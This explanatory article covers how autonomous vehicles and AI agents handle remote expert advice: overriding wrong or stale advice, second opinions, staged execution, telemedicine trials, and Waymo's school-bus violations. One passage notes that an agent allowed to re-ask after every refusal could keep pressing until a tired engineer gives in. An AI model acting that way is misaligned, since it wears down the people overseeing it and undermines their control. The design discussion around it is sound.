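Driverless vehicle companies say that wrong advice should not be dangerous. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars can reject suggestions, and that it tests this in every software release. Interiano said that Aurora's trucks follow advice only if they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's cars can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the school-bus case casts doubt on these assurances. It asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow link had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agents without US licences work in the Philippines, not Michigan, and Waymo's link to its US centres is normally fast. The Office also asks why the car followed unsafe advice, and that question is harder to dismiss.

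The companies' examples mostly concern physical danger. In a Waymo video from 2024, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Motional's cars will not proceed if an object is in the planned path. But the agent in Michigan supplied a false fact rather than a path. That fact may have made an illegal manoeuvre look legal, and the lane ahead was presumably clear. A car could therefore be good at refusing paths that would hit someone and still accept a wrong answer about a stop sign.

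One incident does not show how often this happens. Motional says that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars, but Waymo and May Mobility treated the same question as confidential. None of the published letters gives the number of times a car rejected advice, or how often it was right to do so. In 2025 Waymo had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance. Waymo says the audit covered training, daily operations and whether the agents were advising rather than driving. These checks are useful, but they do not measure how a car responds to wrong advice.

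### Between obeying and overriding

A system that always follows the expert's advice repeats all of the expert's errors, while one that overrides the expert whenever they disagree gains nothing by asking. Suppose a system would answer 60 percent of its hard yes-or-no questions correctly by itself, an expert would answer 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 questions they would disagree about 420 times, and the expert would be right in about 360 of those cases.

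Always overriding the expert would be a bad policy, since it would lead to 400 errors instead of 100. But the system had the right answer to 60 of the 100 questions that the expert got wrong, so a disagreement is a good reason to check before acting, even though the expert is usually right. In the other 40 cases, both gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

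Designers can limit the checking to advice that makes the system less cautious, and let advice that makes it more cautious take effect at once. Under this rule, a "yes" about the bus would have kept the car where it was, and a "no" would have made it look again for flashing lights and stop arms. The car would sometimes have waited needlessly behind a broken-down bus. Designers also have to define "cautious" for each situation, because stopping is not always the cautious choice.

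If the check contradicts the advice, the system can report the conflict to the expert and include its evidence. The car might have replied, "The camera shows a red sign extended from the side of the bus. Is this a stop arm?", and attached the picture. This takes a few seconds on a fast link and gives the expert something specific to correct. But an agent that may ask again after every refusal can keep asking until a tired engineer gives in, so software outside the agent should reopen a question only when there is new evidence.

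A second expert can also help if they answer without seeing the first expert's reply. In the school-bus example, a second "No" would lower the chance of active signals from 32 percent to about 2 percent. That figure assumes the two experts make unrelated mistakes. If a passing car hid the stop arms in the picture, both would probably make the same mistake, so the second expert should get a newer picture or another camera's view. Second opinions also lengthen the queue, which is a reason to reserve them for conflicts over actions the system cannot undo.

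Finally, the system can carry out the advice one step at a time and test each result. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to apply a correction to 4,000 customer records, and the correction damages one in every hundred. A trial on a single record would probably miss the problem. A trial on 100 records has a 63 percent chance of including at least one damaged record, and a trial on 500 has a 99 percent chance. The agent should start with a batch large enough to reveal a rare error but small enough to repair. Testing in stages doesn't work for actions that are hard to divide, such as passing a bus or firing a rocket engine.

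### Advice that goes out of date

Correct advice can become wrong before the system uses it. If a fact changes at a constant rate *c*, the chance that it has not changed after time *t* is e^(−*ct*). The table compares a bus's signals, which might change once a minute on average during a stop, with a road closure that lasts eight hours on average.

| Age of the answer | Bus signals unchanged | Road still closed |
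|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 92% | More than 99.9% |
| 30 seconds | 61% | 99.9% |
| 5 minutes | Less than 1% | 99% |

To be 99 percent sure that the signals had not changed, the car would need an answer less than 0.6 seconds old. Waymo's agents reply within seconds on average, which is too slow. When a fact changes this quickly, the expert can explain what the car is looking at, but the car has to check the current state just before it moves.

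Some companies have designed their systems to check remote advice before acting on it. Motional's cars reassess their surroundings as they carry out a manoeuvre. Zoox says its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the adviser saw stale information. May Mobility's software blocks expired commands. An expiry time is simple to enforce, but it does not help if the situation changes before the command expires.

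Spaceflight controllers say they are commanding "in the blind" when they send a command without current data from the vehicle. They normally avoid this because the effect of a command depends on the vehicle's state when it arrives. Suppose a ship near Mars has two cooling pumps and pump A fails. Earth sends the command "switch pumps", but the crew has already switched to pump B, so the command turns the failed pump back on. Controllers may still command in the blind when a spacecraft has fallen silent and they have little to lose.

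Better wording reduces the risk. For example, "Use pump B" has the same result whichever pump is running, and repeating it does no harm. An expert can also state the conditions under which the advice holds. In the example below, an engineer answers the invented request from the agent that was moving customer records. The engineer has confirmed that refunds explain the differences for 19 of the 23 customers, but is still investigating the other four.

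| Part of the answer | What the engineer writes |
|---|---|
| Basis | Data from 02:50 and the refund program's log |
| Action | Copy the balances of the 19 refunded customers from the old database to the new one |
| Conditions | The refund program has finished, and the 19 old balances still match its log |
| Expected result | Only the other 4 customers' balances still differ |
| Expiry | 05:15 |
| If anything is different | Make no more changes, send the new readings and keep the 05:30 fallback |

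The agent tests the conditions immediately before it acts. The database can enforce some of them itself by changing a balance only if it still has the value the engineer saw. If another program alters the balance just beforehand, the database rejects the agent's change.

A condition on the expert's advice helps only if the system can measure it. For example, "Go when the stop arms have folded" would not have helped a car that could not recognise stop arms. The expert may also leave out a condition because it seems obvious, so the expected result has to serve as a last check.

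### How much remote experts improve results

Besides avoiding harm from bad advice, a designer needs to know how much a remote expert helps. The study of in-flight medical calls had no comparison group, but researchers have run randomised trials in intensive care.

The largest result comes from TELESCOPE, a trial in 30 Brazilian intensive care units where specialists did not routinely lead daily rounds. *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial* describes its design. The researchers assigned whole units, not individual patients, to remote help or usual care. In units assigned remote help, an intensive care specialist joined the local team by video each day to review the patients and held monthly meetings about the unit's performance.

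The main measure was how long patients stayed in intensive care. HealthDay's *Tele-ICU Rounds Ineffective in Shortening ICU Stay for Patients* reports an average stay of 8.1 days with remote rounds and 7.1 days without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial included 1,794 patients in the baseline period and 15,230 after the remote rounds began, but they came from only 30 units, and patients in the same unit share staff and equipment. The trial is therefore less precise than the number of patients suggests, and it does not rule out a modest benefit.

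Earlier studies of remote intensive care reported better results. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* lists lower mortality, shorter hospital stays and faster responses to alarms among the improvements that researchers have linked to it. In one well-known study of 6,290 patients at a medical centre in Massachusetts, hospital mortality fell from 13.6 percent before remote care began to 11.8 percent afterwards, and the average hospital stay fell from 13.3 to 9.8 days.

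There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- **Other changes.** As in the I-PASS handover study, hospitals may have improved in other ways at the same time. If mortality was already falling by 0.9 percentage points a year, it would drop from 13.6 to 11.8 percent in two years without any remote care. TELESCOPE avoided most of this problem by following units with and without remote rounds over the same period.
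- **Another kind of help.** Critical Care Reviews points out that earlier programmes ranged from continuous monitoring, with authority to intervene, to scheduled advice. The Massachusetts team watched patients around the clock. A patient in TELESCOPE who got worse an hour after the daily round might have waited 23 hours for the next one.
- **Limits at the bedside.** Advice can't supply a missing nurse, drug or machine.
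- **The choice of measure.** A patient who would have died on the second day but survives may stay for weeks, so better care can lengthen the average stay.

The first two reasons probably matter most, but none of these studies can separate them. In ERIC, a Berlin trial summarised in the same analysis plan, remote support made hospitals follow good practice more closely, but the trial did not show better results for patients. TELESCOPE did not find a comparable improvement even in the care.

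ISGlobal (2024), a partner in TELESCOPE, concluded that the best way to provide remote intensive care is still unknown. A second trial adds help from other professions and a programme to improve quality and safety. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices* describes how 25 units were to start at different times, in random order, between January 2024 and January 2026. The staggered start serves the same purpose as in the I-PASS study.

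Remote stroke care is more like escalation because it concerns one urgent decision. A clot-dissolving drug can limit the damage from a blocked artery, but it can cause fatal bleeding, and its benefit shrinks with every hour. In the STRokE DOC trial in California, published in 2008, specialists advised distant hospitals on 222 patients. The consultations were randomly assigned to use the telephone alone or to also let the specialist see the patient and the brain scan by video. Reviewers later judged 98 percent of the video decisions correct, compared with 82 percent of the telephone decisions.

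Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to have recovered well after three months. The trial was too small to detect a moderate difference, and many patients would have received the same treatment either way. It also compared two ways of reaching an expert and had no group that went without one. So the trial is good evidence that experts decide better when they can see the evidence themselves, but it doesn't show that the decisions improved recovery.

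These trials suggest measuring decision quality and final results separately for an autonomous system. They are weaker evidence about novel anomalies, because most intensive care and stroke patients have conditions that doctors already understand.

### Turning a solved case into a procedure

Once an expert has solved a fault, the next system that meets it should not have to ask. This requires a record that someone who was not there can use. It should contain:

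- the readings before, during and after the fault, with their times
- the question, every answer, and any advice that the system rejected
- each action and its result, including those that failed
- the signs that distinguish this fault from similar ones
- the conditions under which the remedy is safe
- the remaining doubts about the cause.

A system may recover for reasons unrelated to the last thing anyone did. If possible, engineers should recreate the fault in a simulator and check whether it disappears with the remedy and persists without it.

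Driverless car companies already use some of their cases for training. When a May Mobility agent handles a request poorly, the company builds a training simulation of the event. Motional trains its driving software on plans that its staff have reviewed. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6 percent did. The drop suggests that the cars learned to handle these obstacles, but Motional published only shares, not totals, so growth in other requests may also have lowered the percentage.

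Reusing answers is dangerous if nobody checks them. If Waymo had added the "No" from Austin to its training data, its cars might have learned that a bus with extended stop arms is safe to pass. An answer should enter the training data only after someone has confirmed it against what happened.

A new procedure also needs a test that it could fail. Engineers should replay the original case, then vary it with rain, another type of bus or a hidden stop arm. They should include cases where the procedure must not apply, such as a parked bus with its lights off. Even if a remedy works in 10 out of 10 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. It would take about 300 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 1 percent.

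The recall shows that testing before release is not enough. Waymo validated its correction and had installed it in every affected car within eight weeks of the first known incident, but the violations continued. Koopman asks how anyone can trust a company that says a problem is fixed after its earlier fixes failed. He also notes that most reports came from Austin because school buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Operators should look for similar outside records, since a system that fails to recognise a fault will not report it.

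The old restriction should stay in place until a procedure has passed these checks. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. A company could instead keep its cars away from bus routes during those hours, or require a second agent to confirm any answer that would send a car past a bus. It can lift the restriction in one district first, and restore it if the cameras record another violation.
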